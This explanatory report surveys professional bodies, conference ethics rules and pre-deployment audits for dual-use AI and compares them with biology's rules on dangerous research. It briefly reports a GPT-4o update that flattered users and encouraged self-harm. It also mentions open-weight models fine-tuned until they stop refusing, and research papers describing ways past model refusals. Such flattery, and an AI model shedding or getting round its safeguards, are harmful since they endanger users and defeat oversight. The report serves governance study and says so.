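# Professional bodies and industry codes for dual-use AI: publication norms and pre-deployment audits

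## What are publication norms and pre-deployment audits, and who can set them?

A publication norm is a shared expectation among researchers about what to publish, in how much detail, when and to whom. In a pre-deployment audit, an independent outsider checks an AI developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard before the developer puts a system into use. Both apply to AI work that can do serious harm as well as good. Governments can impose either by law. Professional bodies, which are organisations of practitioners that set standards for their conduct or competence, can also impose either within limits. Groups of companies can do the same by adopting an industry code, a set of joint commitments with or without a penalty for breach.

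In this field, "publication" includes preprints (papers posted online before peer review), computer code and trained models. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations on responsible publication, uses the word broadly because AI researchers share their results through blog posts and open-source code as well as through journals and conferences.

### Dual-use research

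Dual-use research produces results that can be used both for good and to cause serious harm. In the usual example, from biology, research into which changes would let a virus spread more easily may help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also guide someone who wants to make one. For AI, Partnership on AI gives the example of video manipulation using face-swapping, which a film studio can use for digital effects and anyone else can use to make fake footage of a person who never consented.

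Without the threshold set by the word "seriously", that definition would cover nearly everything, because almost any advance in the life sciences could help somebody do harm, and so could a better method of training neural networks. Governments therefore define a narrower class. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) starts from the position that the potential benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks and that nobody should carry it out. According to a legal summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy also moves from a list of named pathogens towards a test of outcomes, so work on any biological agent may fall under it. In 2021, when AI researchers had agreed on neither a list nor a test, Partnership on AI suggested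 risk levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

A norm also cannot rely only on authors to flag their own work. Life scientists have discussed dual-use research for decades, yet WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that many may not fully recognise when their own research has dual-use potential.

### Why publication and deployment are the points of control

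In principle, an outsider could step in at any stage of a project, from the first idea to the finished product. Employers and funders mostly control the early stages, and the US policy works there by refusing federal money. A learned society or conference usually first hears of a piece of work when researchers submit a paper. They want it accepted because, as Partnership on AI observes, formal publication leads to jobs, tenure, grants, citations and prestige. Deployment is the comparable moment for a company, which wants customers and needs them to trust the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an auditing system, reports that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues in pre-deployment tests and that developers dealt with them before release.

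Research and models can bypass checks made at publication or release. Authors can skip peer review by posting a preprint, which is presumably why a preprint publisher joined the journals at the September 2025 meeting that WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes. A company can use a model internally long before any customer sees it, and Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise from a model that never reaches the public. A pre-release audit also covers only one version of a model at one time, and they add that its conclusions may mislead within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

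A developer publishes a research result and deploys a product at the same time when it releases a model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and the developer cannot undo the release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way because it had released the weights, and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can make a model harder to find by no longer offering it, but copies already on other people's machines keep working.

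Users can easily switch off a safeguard filter that ships with a model's weights, and they can train the model further ("fine-tune" it) until it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models this way. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk from the largest models, because these take so much computing power and skill to run and modify. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, co-wrote the framework and has an interest in this argument, but it is plausible. The framework still says developers should set the warning thresholds in pre-release tests more conservatively for open models than for closed ones, because an open release is irreversible.

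It is harder to say how much harm a single release adds. One approach, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is to judge a release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. OpenAI also found that open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. With such figures, each developer can truthfully argue that its own release changes little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large one. No developer acting alone has much reason to count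 the total, which is perhaps the best argument for a rule that several developers share.

A norm against releasing model weights would also stop outside researchers from inspecting open models for flaws and comparing their behaviour with the developer's claims, and it would block some safety research that needs direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues propose staged deployment as a partial answer, in which the developer gives limited access first, watches for unexpected uses and only then decides whether to release the weights in full.

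### One safety claim: evaluation, audit and assurance

Suppose a company says that its new model, with safeguards on, will not help a stranger break into a computer network. A buyer could ask for three kinds of evidence.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, testers, who may be the company's own staff, might send the model several hundred requests for help with a computer intrusion, some of them disguised, and count how often it complies. This measurement does not show whether the company later released a different version, ran the test five times and reported the best score, or switched off the safeguards for certain customers.

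An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. To check a safety claim, an auditor might compare the tested version with the released one, read the system logs, test a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do if they failed, and interview the people who approved the launch. The auditor may also run new evaluations. Brundage and colleagues divide an audit into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. They explain that verification alone would not be enough, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety before deploying this system" would pass easily without showing that the system is safe. Someone other than the company therefore needs to help write the standard.

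Assurance is the wider practice of gathering and reporting evidence that a system can be trusted, and audits are one form of it. A hospital that wants to buy the model would look at the test results, the audit report, records of incidents, monitoring after release and perhaps a certificate for how the company manages its AI work. Under the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the developer, the organisation that deploys the system or an outside firm may each provide assurance. The developer can therefore assure its own product but cannot audit it in the sense used here.

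Not all writers use these terms in the same way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for checks on the technology and calls the combination of technical and process checks "assurance", partly because "audit" suggests punishment. Other authors use "audit" to cover the whole life of a system, so two documents that use the word may describe quite different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues focus their proposal on closed-weight models and say that only some of it applies to open-weight ones. One of the fullest designs for AI audits is therefore least developed for open-weight releases, which nobody can undo. Many of the proposal's authors also work at organisations that test AI systems, so their case for more outside testing deserves the usual caution about conflicts of interest.

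### The bodies and whom they can bind

**Learned societies** admit individuals as members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), Britain's Chartered Institute for IT (BCS) and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) can hold their members to rules of conduct. Where they run journals or conferences, they can also set terms for anyone who submits a paper, member or not. BCS also awards chartered status to practitioners, and IEEE writes technical standards. ACL matters chiefly because it runs leading conferences on language processing. None of the four has authority over its members' employers.

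**Conference organisers** have authors and reviewers rather than members. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) are among the main venues for machine-learning research, and their rules bind anyone who submits a paper, but only for that paper. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work. Many authors and reviewers work in corporate laboratories, so conference rules also apply to papers from companies, but not to their products.

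**Company groups** have firms as members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models. Unlike a learned society, such a group can commit a company directly, but only to terms the company has accepted. Any strict code would also be written by the same companies it would restrain.

**Mixed groups** such as Partnership on AI bring companies together with academics and civil society organisations. They can bind hardly anyone, so the influence of their recommendations depends on how broad their membership is. Partnership on AI presents its 2021 paper on publication as a basis for discussion.

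**Standards organisations** are less directly involved. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national member bodies and jointly publish AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Separate firms issue the certificates, and in Britain the national accreditation service, UKAS, checks that these firms are competent. UKAS was still piloting this check for ISO/IEC 42001 when the UK government published its roadmap. A certificate covers the organisation's management and does not show that a particular model is safe.

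### Their levers, and the way out

The most direct step a venue can take is to refuse a paper. In 2020 a university announced that Springer would publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces, and a large group of researchers protested in an open letter. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and had been rejected. Partnership on AI suggests that a venue could instead redact the dangerous parts, ask for staged release or let only vetted people see the code.

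Expulsion from ACM is usually a less serious penalty than it sounds, because people can train and publish models without being members. Teachers, dentists and lawyers, by contrast, must adhere to professional standards to practise.

A body can also certify people, so that employers and clients know whom to trust. BCS has called for people who work in AI assurance to be registered. The UK government thinks certifying or registering individuals is more promising in the near term than certifying methods or accrediting firms, but the question of who should judge an auditor's competence has not been settled.

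Marks for products and companies influence developers when third parties require them. If a government department buys only audited systems, or an insurer covers only audited developers, a company loses money when a body withholds its mark. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude AI-related harm because they cannot price it, and argue that audits would supply the missing information. If no buyers or insurers insist on the mark, developers have an incentive to be careless, because a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost.

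The slowest method is to write a standard that the law later adopts. A legislature may refer to an existing standard because drafting a new one takes time and expertise. Courts can adopt a standard without legislation if they ask whether a company that caused harm had followed recognised practice. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms on access and disclosure as a form of "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later require.

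A person or company can often leave any of these bodies and carry on working, which weakens them all. A rejected author can submit elsewhere or post the paper online immediately. A company can resign from a forum and keep its customers. Those who stay then carry burdens that those who leave avoid, and the public remains exposed to the least careful developer, a risk that Brundage and colleagues raise about auditing that only some companies accept. Open weights make the problem worse, because one developer outside the arrangement can release a model that everyone inside it had agreed to hold back, and it cannot be recalled afterwards.

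A similar limit applies even to funders that can impose large penalties. Mondaq reports that a researcher or institution that breaches the new US biology policy can lose eligibility for federal money for up to five years. That is a severe threat to a university laboratory but a much weaker one to a company with private capital. A developer has a strong reason to stay only if leaving would mean losing something it cannot get elsewhere. For most AI companies that means customers, insurance or the legal right to sell, and professional bodies control none of these by themselves.

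## What do AI conferences and societies require of dual-use papers, and does it work?

The largest AI venues attach ethical conditions to the papers they publish. In 2026 these conditions mostly require authors to consider and describe misuse, and few require anyone to change a method, delay a paper or hold back a model.

### The rules in 2026

In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to attach a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. Authors should consider how their work could harm society, but they do not have to write a separate section on broader impacts. They may discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, though the discussion counts towards the nine-page limit and so leaves less room for results. The handbook advises reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors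 who are open about possible harms. However, reviewers rate each paper from 1 to 6, and a paper with unaddressed ethical considerations should not get a 5 or a 6.

NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, with two clauses that apply directly to dual-use work. The conference does not accept "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". The word "primary" narrows this a good deal. A paper on tracking small moving objects from the air would probably pass as computer vision, although an army could use the method for targeting. Under the other clause, models with a high risk of misuse should be "released with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model". NeurIPS does not define high risk. Its example of a safeguard is making users accept a code of conduct before they get access, which would do little to control a model whose weights are already public.

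Under the same code, authors who release a model should make its code, weights and settings accessible so that outsiders can examine it. For a dangerous model, this conflicts with the instruction to control access, and the code includes no guidance on which comes first. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. If authors breach the code, NeurIPS can refuse or revoke publication and inform their institutions.

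ICML adapted its rules from this code and softened them. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data, and must explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce those risks but does not require it. For an application such as weapons, it expects a thoughtful discussion of the dangers.

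ICML also excuses authors from dealing comprehensively with risks from unforeseeable or speculative uses of a general-purpose method. This is reasonable for the inventor of a new optimisation algorithm, who cannot list every model that others will train with it. But it may also excuse much of the research that makes AI systems more dangerous, since a better training method can make a model better at hacking as well as at other tasks.

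ACL has the most concrete rule of the three. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Authors who find a new technique for making a model behave harmfully must try to contact its developer at least 30 days before they publish the technique anywhere, including on a preprint server. They must also record whom they contacted, how and when, and any reply. The 30 days can run during peer review. ACL has applied the rule since 25 April 2025.

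A conference can check compliance with this rule by asking for the authors' dated message to the developer. The rule also covers preprints, which NeurIPS allows authors to post before and during review, so a dangerous method may be public for months before an ethics reviewer sees it. However, the rule applies only to specific, previously unpublished adversarial techniques, not to a model that gives harmful answers without one. It also works best when the developer can fix the system, and developers cannot fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. ACL requires less of other kinds of paper. According to the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* for ACL Rolling Review, the society's shared reviewing system, a section on ethical considerations is not mandatory.

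The ACM and IEEE codes of ethics are much more general and apply to members' conduct at work as well as to their papers. Under the ACM code, last revised in 2018, members must avoid harm, consider how their decisions could affect everyone concerned, and mitigate unintended harm. They should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. IEEE members promise to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger it. Read literally, these duties cover most dual-use AI research, but neither code gives researchers a way to judge how likely or serious a harm must be to justify delaying a paper or withholding model weights.

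### Who decides on a flagged paper

Suppose researchers submit a paper to NeurIPS about an AI agent that finds and exploits flaws in websites. Ordinary reviewers read it first, mainly for its technical quality. Any of them, or the area chair (the senior researcher who supervises the paper's review), can flag it for a possible breach of the code of ethics.

The paper then goes to ethics reviewers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each reviewer to take up to five papers, either in the main period from 6 to 20 July or in an emergency period until 13 August. They judge whether the concern is valid, whether the first reviewers missed anything, and whether the authors have done enough about the risk. In its 2024 guidelines, NeurIPS told ethics reviewers that a paper does not need to resolve a risk completely. For the paper on website attacks, the authors would see the comments and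 could reply, but could not submit a revised version at this stage.

The area chair considers the ethics comments with the technical reviews and makes an initial decision with a more senior colleague. Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers. The program chairs, who run the reviewing process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, but NeurIPS reserves this for extreme cases. Its organisers stress that ethics review is not meant as a punishment, and that when they rejected papers in the past, they gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

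NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and researchers whose papers are accepted choose whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects researchers from mistaken accusations, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to see and learn from how the conference handled difficult cases.

Other venues divide the work in a similar way. Under ACL's *ethical review recommendations*, ethics chairs look at flagged papers first and pass them to ethics reviewers only if necessary. For the 2025 conference, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a target of 48 hours for this first look and two reviewers per paper where possible. ICML sends suspected plagiarism and fraud straight to its program chairs. In the 2022 NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers, but the track chairs made the final decision, according to *Reflections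 on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). In all of these arrangements where the decision-maker is known, ethics chairs and reviewers advise the people who judge the science.

### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

NeurIPS adopted its present rules after trying a stricter one for a year. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the negative as well as the positive consequences of their work. NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in every paper for its 2020 conference. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors who thought it irrelevant to their work could write that it was not applicable.

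The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 replaced the compulsory section with the checklist, which included a question on whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chairs had surveyed authors and concluded that people wanted more guidance and flexibility. The discussion of impacts now counted towards the page limit, which NeurIPS raised by one page to make room for this and other new requirements. The chairs also strengthened ethics review. From 2021 they could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, which they could not do in 2020. NeurIPS introduced a provisional code of ethics in 2022 and the full code in 2023.

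Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements written under the 2020 requirement from all 1,898 accepted papers, measured their length and counted words associated with benefits and harms. The mean length was 169 words and the median was 138. About 10% of papers opted out, sometimes with just the words "Not applicable". Opting out was most common in theory (25%) and optimisation (24%), and rare in applied work (2%). The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

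The NeurIPS statements contained synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy, since an author can describe a harm without using any of these words. In a survey they cite, nearly half of the authors who responded had finished the statement in under an hour, and the great majority took under two. Authors had little reason to spend longer, because NeurIPS set no quality standard for the statements.

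Most authors left the section out once it became optional. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. The search could have missed discussions that used other words, but the researchers read a dozen of the remaining papers and found none.

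They then read a random sample of 231 statements closely. In 14%, authors blamed possible harm on malicious users, and in 7.8%, authors argued that theoretical work has no societal impact. Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only 5 (2.2%) described one that the authors had carried out. Among the examples the researchers quote, one lists technical settings that would make a privacy attack harder, while another says only that people should ensure nobody uses the method for harmful purposes.

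Some authors also reasoned that their paper carried the same risks as others in its subfield and added no new ones. Ethics reviewers sometimes agreed. One saw no obstacle to accepting a paper on image generation because malicious use was not unique to its method. This is the argument from marginal risk again, applied to papers instead of models. Reviewers who assess papers one at a time are not responsible for assessing what a whole line of research makes possible.

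### How reliably reviewers flag papers

Ethics review can only help if someone refers the right papers to it. In 2021, NeurIPS could test how consistently papers are flagged because it gave 882 submissions to two independent committees each, as part of a wider experiment on reviewing. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that one set of committees flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of less than one paper, so the committees were responding to something in the papers. However, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other.

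Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. When two of them read a flagged paper, at least one saw no ethical issue in 61% of cases, and in 42% of those cases the other one did. Reviewers flagged 265 of the conference's 9,122 submissions, and in nearly every case only one reviewer did so. Some flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for instance because the results were poorly presented. Reviewers also missed papers that used withdrawn datasets or generated fake faces and voices. The chairs found these later by searching for keywords.

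Similar problems arose the following year. Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 flagged papers in the main track, and 103 of them, about a quarter, had no apparent ethical issue. More than 112 flags came with no explanation.

The share of flagged submissions fell from 4.37% to 3.77% in 2023. NeurIPS (2023), in its review of that year's process, took this as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously, but the figures cannot support that conclusion. Reviewers in the main track had to name a specific concern for the first time that year, which would by itself discourage careless flags. Reviewers also agreed so little with one another that a small change in the rate means very little.

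Most flags also do not concern dual use in the sense of serious harm from misuse. In 2021 reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications, a category that includes human rights concerns. They flagged 51 for privacy and security, 47 for research integrity problems such as plagiarism, and 34 for discrimination or bias, with some papers in more than one category. The studies of ethics review therefore test how well conferences influence authors in general, and give only indirect evidence about, for example, a paper that would help someone design a toxin.

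### What authors change afterwards

Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021, covering every accepted paper that went through ethics review and the few rejected ones whose authors agreed to make them public. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in each reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. The suggestions were mostly modest. Two thirds of the reviews asked authors to add material, such as a paragraph on misuse, and 6.3% asked them to remove something. About half recommended identifying or discussing a problem, and 27.1% recommended doing something to reduce it. NeurIPS only checked whether authors had kept their promises when it had made acceptance conditional on them.

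*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tests what happens to such promises when nobody checks. It uses papers from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, which publishes all submissions and their reviews. The researchers extracted 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag from a total of 47,893, and 1,857 of those had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched a public index of scholarly papers for later versions, read each likely pair by hand and found 446 resubmissions. For each one, they located the original concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

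In 217 cases they saw no change related to the concern. In another 153 the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a limitation or toning down a claim. In the remaining 76 papers (17%), the authors had changed what they did. They had altered both procedures and methods in 57 of these, mainly procedures in 14 and mainly methods in 5. Procedures here include consent, oversight and data access, while methods include the data, the models and the experiments. Some authors had removed information that identified people or restricted the release of their data, and others had added safety evaluations.

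To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and interviewed three authors. They found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped these concessions once the conference rejected the paper. The next venue's reviewers usually don't know about the earlier flag and may not raise the concern again. In most of the 25 histories, only one reviewer had raised it. One interviewee described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted several criticisms as fair but thought the main one was about presentation.

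The 17% figure may understate or overstate the effect of ethics flags. It leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, who may be the ones ethics review influenced most. It also leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes before publication. But some of the 76 groups may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag, and there was no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often that happens.

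A lack of change is also not always a failure. Many NeurIPS flags were mistaken, and some ICLR flags presumably were too. In 6 of the 25 histories, the authors were already following the relevant practice before the reviewer raised it. But mistaken flags probably don't account for most of the 370 papers whose methods and procedures stayed the same, and 153 groups of authors took the concern seriously enough to rewrite their text.

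### Offensive AI agents

The closest evidence on plainly dual-use research comes from papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced such agents. Each agent used a language model to choose and carry out attacks on a real or simulated target, as a penetration tester hired to find weaknesses would. Happe and Cito scored every paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of research ethics for computing, and from the rules of security conferences, which have their own ethics committees.

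They found that 31 papers (57%) acknowledged that somebody could misuse the agent, while 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. A countermeasure counted as concrete if it involved reporting a flaw to those who could fix it, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or advising defenders specifically on attacks by language models. Including general advice, such as hardening one's systems, raised the figure to 33%. By contrast, 91% of papers described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. Twenty-one papers published the agent's source code, and another 6 printed the prompts used to make a model attack.

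Nine papers described bypassing a model's built-in refusals, and none mentioned reporting this to the company that made the model. ACL's disclosure rule could apply to such a paper if the technique was new, but it covers only papers submitted to ACL.

Papers that recognised dual use reported a concrete countermeasure more often (7 of 31) than papers that did not (1 of 23), but the sample is so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. The 35 papers from a database of peer-reviewed work did no better than the 19 others, which the researchers found mainly as preprints. If anything, that second group discussed ethics more often.

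Happe and Cito could count only what the papers reported. Researchers may have withheld code for safety reasons without mentioning it, or contacted a company privately. Even when Happe and Cito credited every such possibility, they found countermeasures in only 70% of papers and some awareness of the danger in 96%. Most of the papers also appeared before the security conferences tightened their rules in 2026, so the survey is more useful as a baseline than as an evaluation of those rules. Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap between awareness and countermeasures, because authors can satisfy most of them by documenting a risk.

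### Box-ticking or habit?

Critics regard ethics statements as box-ticking, because authors write a few sentences to meet the requirement and don't change their research. Defenders expect the statements to influence later projects rather than finished ones, as researchers who have had to think about misuse a few times begin to consider it while they are still choosing what to build.

Some evidence supports the defence. Three quarters of theory papers in 2020 included a real statement, although NeurIPS had told researchers doing very theoretical work that they could opt out. In the survey, some authors who supported the requirement said they most valued the thinking involved, and 16% of respondents had sought outside help. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as one reason they started their own ethics reviews. Such reviews can take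 place before a project begins, when it is still easy to change. Ashurst and colleagues fairly add that a single year with little guidance was too short a trial to show what statements could achieve.

But after the obligation ended, the share of papers that discussed impact dropped from about 90% to about a third within a year, which suggests that the statements had not built a habit. The true fall may be smaller, because the two figures come from different methods and authors in 2021 had less spare room in their papers. A habit could also take longer than a year to form. None of these studies follows the same researchers over several years, which a proper test would require.

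An experiment with the ACM code supports the same conclusion. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short ethical scenarios. They showed some participants the code and told them to consider it, and found no significant difference between their decisions and those of a control group that did not see it. Reading a code once before answering hypothetical questions is a weak intervention, so the result is little evidence about the effects of years of training or of a code with penalties. But it is evidence against the idea that a society can change what its members do by publishing principles and asking members to read them.

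The data favour the critics on the point that matters most for dual-use research, which is that statements and flags seldom lead authors to change a method or restrict a release. They do get authors to describe risks, sometimes well. They may also change authors' habits over the long term, but that effect is largely unmeasured.

Conferences have had more success when they named a specific change, made acceptance depend on it and checked the result. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs took this approach with only nine of the 9,122 papers submitted to the main track. They accepted eight on condition that the authors carried out particular measures, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected the ninth because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. ACL's 30-day rule also sets a specific task and leaves a record that reviewers can inspect, but no study has yet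 measured how well authors comply.

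## What did biology's rules on dangerous publications achieve?

Biologists wrote rules for dangerous research decades before NeurIPS asked for impact statements. Partnership on AI names biosecurity as one of the fields that already have norms and procedures for publishing high-risk work. However, journals have very rarely used those norms to stop a paper. The rules that lasted in biology apply to experiments rather than publications, and funders enforce them.

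### Asilomar, 1975

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether altered bacteria could spread disease if they escaped. The group could not enforce its request, but researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the work could resume.

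Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research could proceed, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher, but that researchers should still defer a few experiments. They accepted almost unanimously that every experiment should have containment built into its design. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The executive committee of the National Academy of Sciences' Assembly of Life Sciences approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) in May, and the organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), published it in a journal in June.

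The statement had no binding force until 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on it. In a comparison of its current and proposed rules, NIH (2026) describes the guidelines as "a term and condition of award". An institution that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research must register a biosafety committee with the agency and report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. The guidelines also cover the institution's recombinant DNA research that has other funders, and NIH can suspend or end its funding if the institution breaks them.

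This arrangement has lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens. Compliance would remain a condition of funding. A senior official at each institution would sign a four-year assurance, which NIH would have to approve.

Asilomar succeeded partly because its organisers kept the agenda narrow. Some participants opposed any regulation as a threat to free inquiry, while others wanted to discuss ethics, public involvement and a ban on biological weapons. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* argues that the organisers built a consensus by treating the problem as technical. This framing also justified leaving control with scientists, as the only people who could solve such a problem.

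Biological weapons were the most serious omission from the Asilomar meeting. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew that many participants were worried about these weapons but feared an alarmist reaction. They excluded the subject on the grounds that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with it. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent scientists to the meeting, was then planning secret weapons work with the same techniques.

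The Asilomar rules protect people against accidents in well-intentioned research. They do not limit publication or address the risk that a reader could learn something dangerous from a published paper. Biologists gave that risk little formal attention until after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

### The editors' statement and the advisory board

In January 2003 a group of journal editors and scientists met in Washington, and *Science*, *Nature* and other journals published their joint statement the following month. The editors promised to deal responsibly with papers that raised security concerns and asked journals to consider how to review them. They insisted that published papers contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. They also said that if an editor concluded that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighed the benefit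 to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it.

The two commitments conflict in the cases that matter, because the details another laboratory needs to repeat an experiment would also help someone misuse it. The statement was voluntary, and it did not explain how to weigh harm against benefit, who should advise an editor, or what should happen to details that a journal left out.

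In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to advise federal agencies on dual-use research. NSABB could recommend that a journal withhold or change a paper but could not order it to. It identified seven categories of research of concern. *Survey samples life scientists' views* (2009) describes a National Academies survey in which fewer than half of the life scientists who said they did dual-use research thought their work fell into any of the seven. A researcher could therefore recognise a danger and still conclude that the board's list did not apply, either because the categories were too narrow or because scientists had a broader idea of dual use than the board did.

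### The H5N1 papers

NSABB's main test came in 2011, after two NIH-funded projects produced versions of H5N1, a bird influenza virus, that could spread between mammals through the air. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The natural virus hardly ever passed from one person to another. It had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though mild cases had probably gone uncounted.

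The government asked NSABB to examine the papers before publication. In December 2011 it announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials passed this on as a request because they had no legal power to compel the journals. The editors took the request seriously but set the condition that the government create a reliable way for responsible scientists to obtain the missing details.

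Health officials needed some of those details because knowing which changes to look for might help them recognise a dangerous strain in birds. Vaccine researchers also had a claim to them. But nobody had decided who would hold the information, who would judge requests from laboratories in dozens of countries, or what would happen if a recipient passed it on. Export-control and freedom-of-information laws complicated any private distribution list. The Dutch government also maintained that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad.

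In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment to allow time for discussion. In February, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them influenza specialists. They concluded that a system for sharing the details would take too long to set up, and preferred publishing both papers in full after a delay.

NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions that explained the findings and their limits more clearly. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of the essential content of Fouchier's. The majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and gave more weight to the benefits for disease surveillance. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, later complained to NIH that the meeting had been arranged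 to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June after the Dutch government granted a licence.

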